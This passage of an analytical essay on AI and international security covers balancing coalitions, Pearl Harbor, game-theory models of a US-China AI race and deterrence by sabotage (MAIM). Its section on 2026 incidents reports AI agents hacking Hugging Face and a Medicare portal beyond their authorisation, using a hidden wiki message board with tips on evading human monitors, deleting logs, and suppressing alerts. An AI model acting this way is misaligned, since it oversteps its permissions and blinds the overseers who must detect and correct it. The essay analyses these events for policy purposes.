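where q is the chance that any given member does nothing. The chance that nobody acts is then qⁿ, which equals (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). If acting costs a fifth of what it is worth, that chance is 4% with two members, 13% with five and 17% with ten. A larger coalition has more resources but is less likely to use them. The members can avoid this by agreeing beforehand which of them will act. If stopping the attacker takes several members at once, each also has to believe that the others will turn up.

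### How often coalitions have stopped would-be hegemons

Balance-of-power theory holds that states tend to combine against any state that threatens to dominate them all. Kenneth Waltz, its best-known modern defender, wrote in 1993 that hegemony leads to balance "through all of the centuries we can contemplate", according to a reader's notes in *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008). Much of the evidence came from modern Europe. For example, France's enemies formed seven coalitions between 1792 and 1815. The first five lost, but Britain and Russia survived each defeat and could try again.

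*Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) looks beyond modern Europe. Its eight case studies cover more than 2,000 years, from the Middle East under Assyria in the 9th century BCE to East Asia up to 1900, and include ancient India, Rome's Mediterranean and the Americas. The results were inconsistent with any theory that predicts a general tendency towards balance. Some coalitions held a would-be hegemon back for a while, but others failed or never formed, partly because of free riding and uncertainty about which state posed the greatest threat. It also mattered whether a conqueror could govern the lands it took and draw on their resources.

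Ancient China is one of the clearest cases of early warning failing to produce a lasting coalition. *The Triumph of Domination in the Ancient Chinese System* (2007), a chapter in Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth's *Balance of Power in World History* (2007), covers this case. In the 350s BCE, the state of Qin began the reforms that made it strong, so its rivals had more than a century of warning. They formed several alliances against it, but these broke up as Qin made separate deals with their members. Between 230 and 221 BCE, Qin conquered its six remaining rivals one at a time. The last of them, Qi, had stayed out of the fighting while the other five fell, and it surrendered almost without a battle.

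Around 200 BCE, Rhodes, Pergamum and other Greek states asked Rome to help them against the kings of Macedon and Syria, misjudging which power they should fear most. Rome helped, and by 146 BCE it dominated Greece. Humans who rely on one powerful AI system to restrain another run a similar risk.

Eight case studies that the researchers chose cannot show how often balancing fails in general, and scholars can disagree about what counts as balancing. But a political scientist who reviewed the book alongside three others reached a similar verdict in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (Duck of Minerva, 2009), arguing that the evidence in the four books contradicts the stronger versions of the theory, though there is a case for a weak one. It seems reasonable to expect that some states will try to stop a would-be hegemon, but not that they will usually succeed.

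### Japan's attack in 1941

Japan's attack on the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, succeeded on the day but helped create the coalition that defeated Japan. On 7 December 1941, about 350 Japanese aircraft sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour and killed more than 2,400 people. Japan lost 29 aircraft. American radar operators had detected the first wave almost an hour before it arrived, but an officer assumed the planes were American bombers due from California.

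Japan's earlier aggression, including its invasion of China in 1937, had led to sanctions and American aid to China, but not to an alliance willing to fight. Nobody doubted who was responsible for the attack on Pearl Harbor, and an alliance then formed quickly. Congress declared war on Japan the next day with a single dissenting vote, and on 1 January 1942, 26 governments promised not to make a separate peace.

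The economic historian Mark Harrison estimates that American output was 5.6 times Japan's in 1941, when Japan attacked the United States, and 7.9 times Japan's by 1944. In 1944 the United States built about 96,000 aircraft and Japan about 28,000.

Japan's planners knew about the imbalance. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the Pearl Harbor attack, had told the prime minister in 1940 that he could do very well for six months or a year but had no confidence in the second and third years. In August 1941, young officials at a government institute simulated a war with the United States and concluded that Japan would lose. Army minister Hideki Tojo reportedly answered that nobody had expected Japan to beat Russia in 1904 either. The government hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that the Americans would then prefer a settlement to a long war. Waiting was also becoming a worse option,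 because the United States had cut off Japan's oil that summer and the navy had reserves for about two years.

The United States could recover from Pearl Harbor because the attack missed most of what the country needed to rebuild. The aircraft carriers were at sea, the bombers did little damage to the fuel tanks and repair yards, and the harbour was so shallow that six of the eight battleships eventually returned to service. Congress had approved a 70% expansion of the navy in 1940, and the shipyards and factories were far out of Japan's reach. Japan could win the battle, but it had no means of eliminating its opponent, such as a plague that killed the workers.

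The Americans also had time. They won their first major victory, at Midway, six months after Pearl Harbor, and the war lasted more than three years after that. An opponent whose capability doubled every month would have been 64 times as capable by Midway.

The Russo-Japanese War shows how much Japan's defeat in the Second World War owed to the coalition against it and to the American will to fight. In 1904, as in 1941, Japan began with a surprise attack on the fleet of a country with a much larger economy, but it won the war in 1905. Russia had to fight thousands of kilometres from its main cities, faced a revolution at home, and had no ally fighting beside it, partly because Britain had promised to join Japan if another power entered the war.

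### The AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A month earlier, another OpenAI agent had broken into a statistics portal run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Neither incident was a takeover attempt, and investigations published up to 1 December 2026 found none among the year's other incidents. The Hugging Face agents were trying to get answers to a hacking test called ExploitGym. The Medicare agent was researching medical spending and tried the portal after failing to get non-public data from another government body. The incidents are still useful evidence about delay, because people had to notice them, work out who was responsible, and decide what to do.

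| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11–13 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI finds it | 19–20 July | By 12 August |
| Public learns of the break-in | 16 July, from Hugging Face | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI tells the victim | 20–21 July | 10 September, in an email read the next day |
| Public learns of OpenAI's role | 21 July | 24 September |
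| A government acts | US Senate investigation reported 10 September; California sues 16 November | Review accepted 10 November; legislation planned for 2027 |

The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the Medicare dates come from documents that the Australian government released in late November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes.

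OpenAI found the Medicare break-in only after 54 days, during a review of billions of test and training runs. In the Hugging Face case, people saw early signs without understanding them. On 12 May, an agent left a note for other agents in a tool for storing software packages, and by the end of the month a team at OpenAI had noticed the resulting message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff decided not to stop the tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

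An outage on 4 July finally led to a security investigation. The security team removed the exposed credentials and rebuilt the storage tool, which wiped the message board. Its leaders did not know what the other team had seen in May, and testing resumed. By 8 July, the agents had got back onto the internet and built a new board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face. They had lost very little when the board was deleted, as had the AI that was unplugged in the Washington exercise.

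Some agents also tried to hide their activity. Fortune (2026), citing research by an independent group, reported that OpenAI's agents used an old German programming wiki as a private message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, some of which gave tips on evading human monitors. When the wiki's moderators began deleting pages, one agent posted a workaround for the others. Semafor's *OpenAI implicated in another hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declined to disclose the incident. During the Hugging Face attack, agents tried to delete or alter records of what they had done, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

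Companies can also keep incidents they have found from the public. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 of those cases public, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. No court has tested the allegation, and most of the 80 may have been minor. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May, but only after The Wall Street Journal asked.

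When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it suspected an autonomous AI agent. The public learned whose agent it was five days later, when OpenAI identified itself. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI says an alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents and then to Hugging Face. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) reconstructed the events from a talk by OpenAI and found that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and was told they had already been revoked. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face.

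Outsiders without a company's records were less certain. The research group Transluce found signs that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website in May and June. It told the government on 28 September that the attempts resembled the work of OpenAI's agents but that it could not confidently link them, according to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) required independent researchers to work inside OpenAI for six days to study the Hugging Face attack. If an AI system ran on stolen or rented computers, no developer would have such records, and a developer in another country might not share them.

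People disagree about the danger. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, blamed a company culture that puts growth ahead of safety and dismissed talk of rogue AI as science fiction. The critic Ed Zitron and the computer scientist Cal Newport questioned whether words like "colluding" suit AI programs, in a discussion that BetaKit recommended under the heading "No, AI is not autonomously hacking".

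People can act before settling this argument, and Bonta sued without accepting OpenAI's description. But their views affect the remedy they want. Those who blame one careless company will want to regulate or punish it, while those who blame the way such systems learn will want rules for every developer. OpenAI makes a version of the second point in its defence, saying the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

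How seriously people take the danger also depends on whose AI caused it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier thought the same attack would have been an international crisis if a Chinese company's model had carried it out. If he is right, a government may overreact to an accident abroad and underreact to a similar one at home.

Most of the responses so far have been separate. Solender and Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported a US Senate investigation in September, and Alabama had issued a subpoena in August. The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, and Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that it plans a regulator that can impose penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that the review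 recommends that officials consider reporting requirements but creates no duty and sets no start date. Until the law changes, companies decide for themselves whether to report. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this to the Australian parliament, though both said they would welcome a legal requirement.

Companies can respond faster than legislatures. On 16 September, OpenAI published rules for disclosing incidents, according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026) reports that after OpenAI began monitoring tests in real time, it told the government of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. It had reported the Medicare break-in 29 days after finding it. Detection also improved, but stopping an agent still took longer. California alleges that on 20 September OpenAI detected an agent's escape within minutes,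 but the training run continued for another two hours.

The Australian government accepted its review 144 days after the Medicare break-in. If serious attempts came at random about once a year, a coalition that took 144 days to prepare would have a 67% chance of being ready for the next one. If attempts came about once a month, the chance would be under 1%. Defenders would be more likely to be ready if they had monitoring, legal powers and a way to shut systems down before the first attempt.

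### Whether small failures come before a large one

Many people expect small AI failures to warn humans before a catastrophic one. AI systems differ in their goals, abilities and patience, so some would presumably act badly before any could take over. The events of 2026 support part of this. Dozens of incidents came to light when no system was known to be able to take over, and the agents often wrote down their thinking. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the group went ahead anyway. These records gave investigators much better evidence than behaviour alone would have.

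The opposing claim is that a capable system with goals of its own would wait until it could win, since an early failure would expose it. The 2026 incidents can't refute this, because a system that was waiting would not have caused any. The behaviour of the Hugging Face agents looks more like persistence and weak restraint than a plan to gain power. OpenAI found that most of them already had the answer they needed but kept hacking because they believed the test also checked how they had got it. The internal version of the test didn't check this, so they gained nothing. Training had also rewarded some agents for similar shortcuts.

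Responding to small failures could make the remaining danger harder to see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 out of 100 misaligned systems act as soon as they can and 20 wait. If developers find and remove 90% of the impatient ones and none of the patient ones, 28 misaligned systems remain, and 20 of them are waiting. The world is safer with fewer such systems, but the share that gives no warning has risen from 20% to 71%. Incidents would have fallen by 90%, so people who judged the danger by the number of incidents would overestimate how much it had fallen.

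That result depends on the response targeting the behaviour people saw. Training a model not to use hidden message boards does little about a system that has never used one. Stronger isolation, tighter control of model weights and fewer routes to the internet also constrain a system that has behaved perfectly. OpenAI says it is doing both. Monitoring probably lies somewhere in between, since a system that expects it can try to defeat it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to California, OpenAI found in the autumn that some agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and that more capable models were harder to supervise.

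Both claims can be true of different systems. More small failures seem likely because the conditions that produced the recent ones remain common, but a failed takeover attempt may not be among them. The warnings will probably resemble those from 2026, which could plausibly be explained by either a careless company or a dangerous system. A coalition that waits for an unmistakable takeover attempt could therefore miss its best chance to prepare. The Americans missed theirs because it took Pearl Harbor to convince them, but they could recover because their factories were still standing.

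## How fear of a rival's decisive win prompts sabotage or attack

A state that fears a surprise attack like Pearl Harbor can attack first, while its rival is still preparing. Its leaders act on what they believe about the rival's chances, so they may start a war to prevent a victory that was never possible. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). In the same collection, James Fearon argues, for much the same reasons as Winter-Levy, that AGI would not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear power. Even if he is right, a government that fears a disarming strike may still attack first.

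### Where an attack starts to look better than waiting

Suppose that a state values its present position at 100 and life under a victorious rival at 0. It believes that the rival's AI project has a chance q of producing a decisive win. An attack would have a chance s of stopping the project, and would cost C in retaliation, lost trade and the risk of a wider war. If the state waits, it can expect 100(1 − q). An attack adds 100sq to this and takes away C, so attacking looks better when

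q > C/(100s).

The table applies this to three kinds of attack, with invented numbers.

| Attack | Chance of stopping the project | Cost | Better than waiting if q is above | Best of the three if q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 3 | 10% | 10–40% |
| Open cyberattack | 60% | 15 | 25% | 40–70% |
| Missile strikes | 90% | 36 | 40% | above 70% |

A state that estimated the danger at 5% would do nothing, and one that estimated it at 50% would launch an open cyberattack, expecting to gain 15 points. If the true danger was 2%, the attacker would instead lose almost 14 points on average, and the rival would lose as well.

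The thresholds also depend on how bad the state expects defeat to be. If it expected a victorious rival to leave it with 60 instead of 0, covert sabotage would make sense only above 25%, a cyberattack only above about 63%, and missile strikes would never make sense. A leading state can therefore reduce the danger of attack by convincing its rivals that it would treat them well, though it would struggle to make that promise believable.

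Waiting is worth more if the state expects to learn something. Suppose q is 30%, and within a year the state will know for certain whether the project is dangerous. On average, covert sabotage now would leave it with 76, while waiting and firing missiles only if the danger proves real would leave it with 86. But the rival might win before the state can act on what it learns. If the chance of that is above about 63%, sabotage now is better. Faster AI progress makes it more likely that a state will learn the truth too late.

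Sarah Kreps and Miles Brundage disagree about how speed affects stability. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which states have to guess at each other's abilities, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and a state that believes its rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent may feel it has to strike first. In the example, speed shortens the period of guessing, as Kreps says, but it also removes the option of waiting. Her argument therefore depends heavily on transparency, which both sides in a close race have reasons to avoid.

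Governments have sometimes resisted this fear. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Covert sabotage has a lower threshold in the example, and governments have found it easier to accept. The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant without starting a war. Neither case involved a rival that might soon dominate everyone, so they are weak evidence about how states would behave if they expected AI to give a rival that power.

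### Root's models of the race to AGI

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) models the race between the United States and China as a series of games, each adding something to the one before. The payoffs below are invented to show how each addition can have the effect Root finds.

The first game is a prisoner's dilemma that the two states play once. If both cooperate, they achieve the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for both to sabotage. Suppose each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both sabotage, while a lone saboteur gets 4 and its victim 0. This dilemma is fairly easy to solve if somebody can enforce an agreement, because any penalty above 1 for sabotage would make cooperation the better choice.

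Root then adds "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. A lone saboteur now gets these weapons first and receives 10, while its victim is left at its mercy and receives −10. Mutual cooperation still gives each state 3, so the gain from cheating on a cooperative rival rises from 1 to 7. A state that expects sabotage has even more reason to sabotage too, because holding back would leave it 11 points worse off. Only a penalty above 11 for sabotage would now make cooperation the better choice whatever the rival does.

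Repeating the game usually helps, because each side can punish the other later. With the first set of payoffs, players with a discount factor above 1/3 would rather cooperate than take 4 once and 1 in every later round. But Root finds that repetition makes the rivalry worse. This can happen if, as in the models of elimination, a win ends the game before the loser can punish the winner.

RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* presents a repeated game in which two states choose, in each period until AGI arrives, to comply with an agreement on restraint, race openly, or cheat in secret. As they come to believe that AGI is near, they expect to have less time to punish cheating, so the threat of punishment deters less.

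Root's wonder weapons make this problem much more serious. Suppose both states have a discount factor of 0.95 a year, and a lone saboteur gets a payoff of 10. The states will then hold back only if they give next year a weight of at least 7/9, or about 0.78. If there is a 10% chance each year that AGI arrives and ends the game, they give next year a weight of 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so the threat of punishment still deters sabotage. The threat fails once the yearly chance passes 18%. If a lone saboteur got only 4, the threat would work until the yearly chance reached about 65%.

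These figures assume that each side always catches the other cheating. If it doesn't, the chance of catching a single act of cheating would have to be at least 38% when the yearly chance of AGI is 5%, 59% when it is 10%, and 83% when it is 15%. Verification therefore has to improve as AGI approaches, and eventually even perfect verification is not enough. RAND suggests tying how a state is treated after AGI to how it behaved before, for example by sharing the benefits only with states that kept the agreement. States would have to set this up early, while they could still punish each other for refusing.

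Root's fourth game lets either side strike first. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3, striking first is worth 2 and suffering a strike is worth −10. Neither side wants to strike a rival it trusts, but restraint is better only if the chance of the rival striking is below 1 in 13, or about 8%. A state that was 90% sure its rival would not strike would therefore attack.

Finally, Root adds risks that threaten both sides and build up over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of dangerous systems to others. These risks could create the conditions for the two states to cooperate on preventing that spread. A shared danger can work like a penalty that nobody has to enforce. If competing adds a chance r of a catastrophe that would lower each side's payoff by 100, then each side's choice to compete lowers its own payoff by 100r on average. With wonder weapons, mutual restraint can sustain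 itself once r is above 7%, and cooperation is the better choice in every case once r is above 11%. A small recurring risk can have the same effect, since a 3% risk in each of ten rounds adds up to 26%.

An earlier prisoner's-dilemma model from RAND likewise suggests that incentives will favour faster development until states build ways to coordinate around common knowledge of the dangers, meaning that each state knows about them and knows that its rival does too.

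*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", in which competition forces players to invest and deploy as fast as possible even though they expect to end up worse off. Shared danger restrains a state only if its own restraint would reduce the danger. If the rival will race anyway, and one more racer would add only 2 percentage points to the risk, the penalty in the example is 2 instead of 11 or more. So Root's hopeful ending depends on both how large each state thinks the danger is and how much it thinks its own conduct affects it.

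### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI, propose using this fear to keep the peace. They call their arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project before it finishes. They would have reason to act even if they expected the state to lose control of its AI, since a runaway system would also threaten them.

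The attacks escalate in steps. First, spies find out what a rival is building. Insiders or hackers can then quietly corrupt training data or model weights so that the finished system performs badly. If that fails, a state can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then bomb the data centre. The last step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think bombing would probably be unnecessary.

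Suppose a project has a 60% chance of producing a decisive win if nobody interferes, and three rivals each have an independent 60% chance of disabling it. If all three try, the chance of a win falls to about 4%. It is doubtful that all three will, because each may prefer to leave the sabotage to the others, a problem known as the volunteer's dilemma.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the situation between the leading AI powers, and that states should make it more stable. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the think tank IAPS, says some critics have confused these two claims. The first is a prediction that the United States will not build superintelligence on its own because Chinese threats or attacks will prevent it. This prediction rests on three premises, and the last two are that China will attack to avoid disempowerment and that the United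 States will back down rather than risk a world war. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the prediction would have about an even chance of being right. If only the last premise were false, the threats would lead to the war they were meant to prevent.

The second claim, a recommendation, is that the safest likely path is for the two countries to increase their AI capabilities slowly together, each under continued threat of sabotage. To make this stable, *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states explain in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a general war. It also recommends that they build data centres far from cities, keep advanced chips away from rogue actors, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary consumer services. Hendrycks, Schmidt and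 Wang do not want the standoff to last for decades. They hope that states eager for the benefits of better AI will accept more transparency in return for less risk of sabotage.

### Objections to MAIM

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) assessed the proposal in a RAND commentary, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr restates his main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat is not credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* relies mainly on hacking and insiders, which partly answers this objection. But covert sabotage may only delay a project, and a state that expects a short delay has little reason to give up.

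Secrecy also makes sabotage a weaker deterrent. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang point out that training runs are unpredictable even without bugs, which would help hide an attack. The victim might then blame its own engineers and start again without learning that anyone objected. It might also blame a rival for an ordinary failure and retaliate. Mueller notes that a state can't deter attacks on its own projects by threatening to punish attackers it can't identify.

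Mazarr next objects that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious threshold at which to attack. Suppose 5% of the projects a state watches are close to a decisive breakthrough. Its analysts recognise 90% of these, but also raise the alarm about 10% of the harmless ones. Only about 32% of their alarms would be correct. In the earlier example, a 32% chance of danger would justify covert sabotage but nothing stronger, and about two in three of the projects the state sabotaged would have been harmless.

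*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that spying on AI companies is easy, because at most of them one unknown flaw in an iPhone or in the messaging program Slack would be enough. It adds that the threat of attack gives a state leverage to demand inspections, and that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules. Better spying would help with projects that are easy to recognise. It would help less if the developers themselves don't know how close they are to a system that can defeat an army, and nobody can say in advance which training run will produce one.

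A state could also escape MAIM by hardening its project against attack until it was too late to stop. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think this is impractical. Data centres above ground can't be defended from hypersonic missiles. Putting them underground would make construction take three to five times as long, cost several hundred billion dollars and make cooling difficult. Rivals could also sabotage the site during construction, recruit insiders or threaten other targets. Even rumours of hardening could cause alarm, so *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that states agree not to try it, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972.

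Mazarr doubts that the threat of attack would hold back a state that expected to finish quickly, because superintelligence itself would let it block an attack. A policy of attacking whoever gets close therefore rewards speed and secrecy. He also thinks MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, by making first strikes official policy. He and his RAND colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other for an unclear danger sign.

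These objections are strongest against open attacks. The threat of sabotage could still slow a reckless project, especially one in a single large data centre. But deterrence that depends on guessing a rival's progress is much less stable than nuclear deterrence, where each side knows roughly what retaliation would do.

### What the alternatives assume about a decisive win

Three other proposals make different assumptions about whether anyone can win. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to be ready for any course AI might take. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge in many small steps, at different times in different fields.

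| Proposal | A decisive win is | Main recommendation | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Possible, and rivals can see it coming | Threaten to sabotage any attempt | Progress that rivals cannot see or reach |
| Katzke and Futerman | Possible, by assumption | Agree not to race, and verify it | A project that looks like ordinary AI work |
| Frelinger and Mueller | Uncertain | Make the AI industry resilient and counter new weapons | Weapons that arrive faster than countermeasures |
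| Mazarr | Unlikely | Promise not to attack, and build resilience | One sudden and obvious threshold |

Katzke and Futerman direct their argument at people who want the United States to race. They point out that gradual gains would let other states keep up, so only a sudden jump that also defeated nuclear deterrence could be decisive. But the prospect of such a jump would give rivals strong reason to attack before it happened. The United States could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand what was at stake, which contradicts the reason for racing; did not know about the project, which is unlikely for one that size; or thought they could win the race themselves, which means that an American victory is far from certain.

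A state that finished first would also have to keep control of the system and stop the people running it from using it to take power at home. If it had a 70% chance of getting past each danger (war, loss of control and a seizure of power), its chance of getting past all three would be about 34%. A state that otherwise expected certain defeat might still accept those odds, but Katzke and Futerman argue that it usually has a better option, because its rivals face the same dangers.

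They therefore see the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint to racing and races only if it thinks the other will. *Against racing to AGI* reaches the same structure by arguing that cooperation and deterrence together raise the value of nobody racing. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 5, racing alone 4, racing together 2, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If inspections warned it of cheating early enough to raise the value of holding back alone to 1.5, any likelihood above one-third would be enough.

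Researchers disagree about whether inspections could work. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and be separate from the rest of the economy. They argue that verification has historically worked in such conditions. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are more doubtful about military AI in general, because it often works the same way as civilian AI and monitoring it would expose military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" that makes military systems recognisable, for example with watermarks or special hardware. A very large training run is probably easier to identify than a military use of an ordinary model. But if algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling every year, in two years a project of the same capability would need only a ninth of the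 computing power and would be easier to hide.

Frelinger and Mueller propose making the American AI industry hard to disable and finding ways to counter the new weapons a rival's AI might produce, rather than trying to win the race or slow it. Their proposal doesn't depend on knowing whether a decisive win is possible. In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), a podcast about the strategy, Mueller warned that seeing the contest as winner-takes-all makes people neglect ways to keep it stable, and Frelinger said fears about the future make countries unpredictable.

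In the example from earlier in this section, if resilience cut every attack's chance of success by two-thirds, covert sabotage would be worthwhile only above a 30% chance of a decisive win, and an open cyberattack only above 75%. Missile strikes would never be worthwhile. Better countermeasures would also make a rival's decisive win less likely, and so weaken the defender's own reasons to attack.

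But a state that meant to win would also protect its project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want data centres to stay vulnerable for this reason, while Mazarr recommends concealing, dispersing and hardening them. If a decisive win is possible, a rival that sees this protection being built has reason to attack before it is finished. If no such win is possible, a well-protected data centre is no threat, and Mazarr is right. Protecting power grids, hospitals and communications should cause much less alarm in either case, because it doesn't help anyone win.

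Mazarr would combine resilience with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence, and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He admits that promises alone would not overcome the distrust between the United States and China, and that leaders who expected a sudden shift in power might still act on it. He thinks they don't expect one now. American officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, and most reports suggest Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. These views may be his most important evidence, since both sides would have to change their minds before fear of a decisive win could cause a war. But they could change quickly if AI started to improve much faster.

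There is little direct evidence about what leaders would do if they feared a rival's decisive win. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes Breakwater, a game researchers use to study when competitors turn to cyberattacks or military force, and how their beliefs about the pace of AI affect the risks they take. Early plays have produced observations and hypotheses for later testing.

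### Restraint between the United States and China

After a September 2026 summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on superintelligence with China, according to Axios. Such a channel could prevent some of the mistakes described above. For example, if an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, officials could tell China before it treated the break-in as sabotage. But the channel could not by itself show either government what the other was building.

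Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, thinks the two countries can agree on more than this without trusting each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. In Root's first game, by contrast, each state's rational choice is sabotage. The results differ because the payoffs differ, particularly in whether a state would rather win alone than have nobody race.

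Whatever the payoffs, a state can honour an agreement only if it knows what its own companies are doing. RAND's model of restraint begins with each state choosing how closely to oversee its AI industry. If either doubts that the other will let its conduct be verified, both may stay opaque, even if they would prefer mutual restraint. RAND recommends registers of computing power, licences, audits and incident reports. It also suggests that a state might help its rival pay for them, since the agreement depends on whichever side finds transparency more costly. In the weeks before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in, a government that relied on companies for its information could not have assured a rival that nothing had gone wrong.
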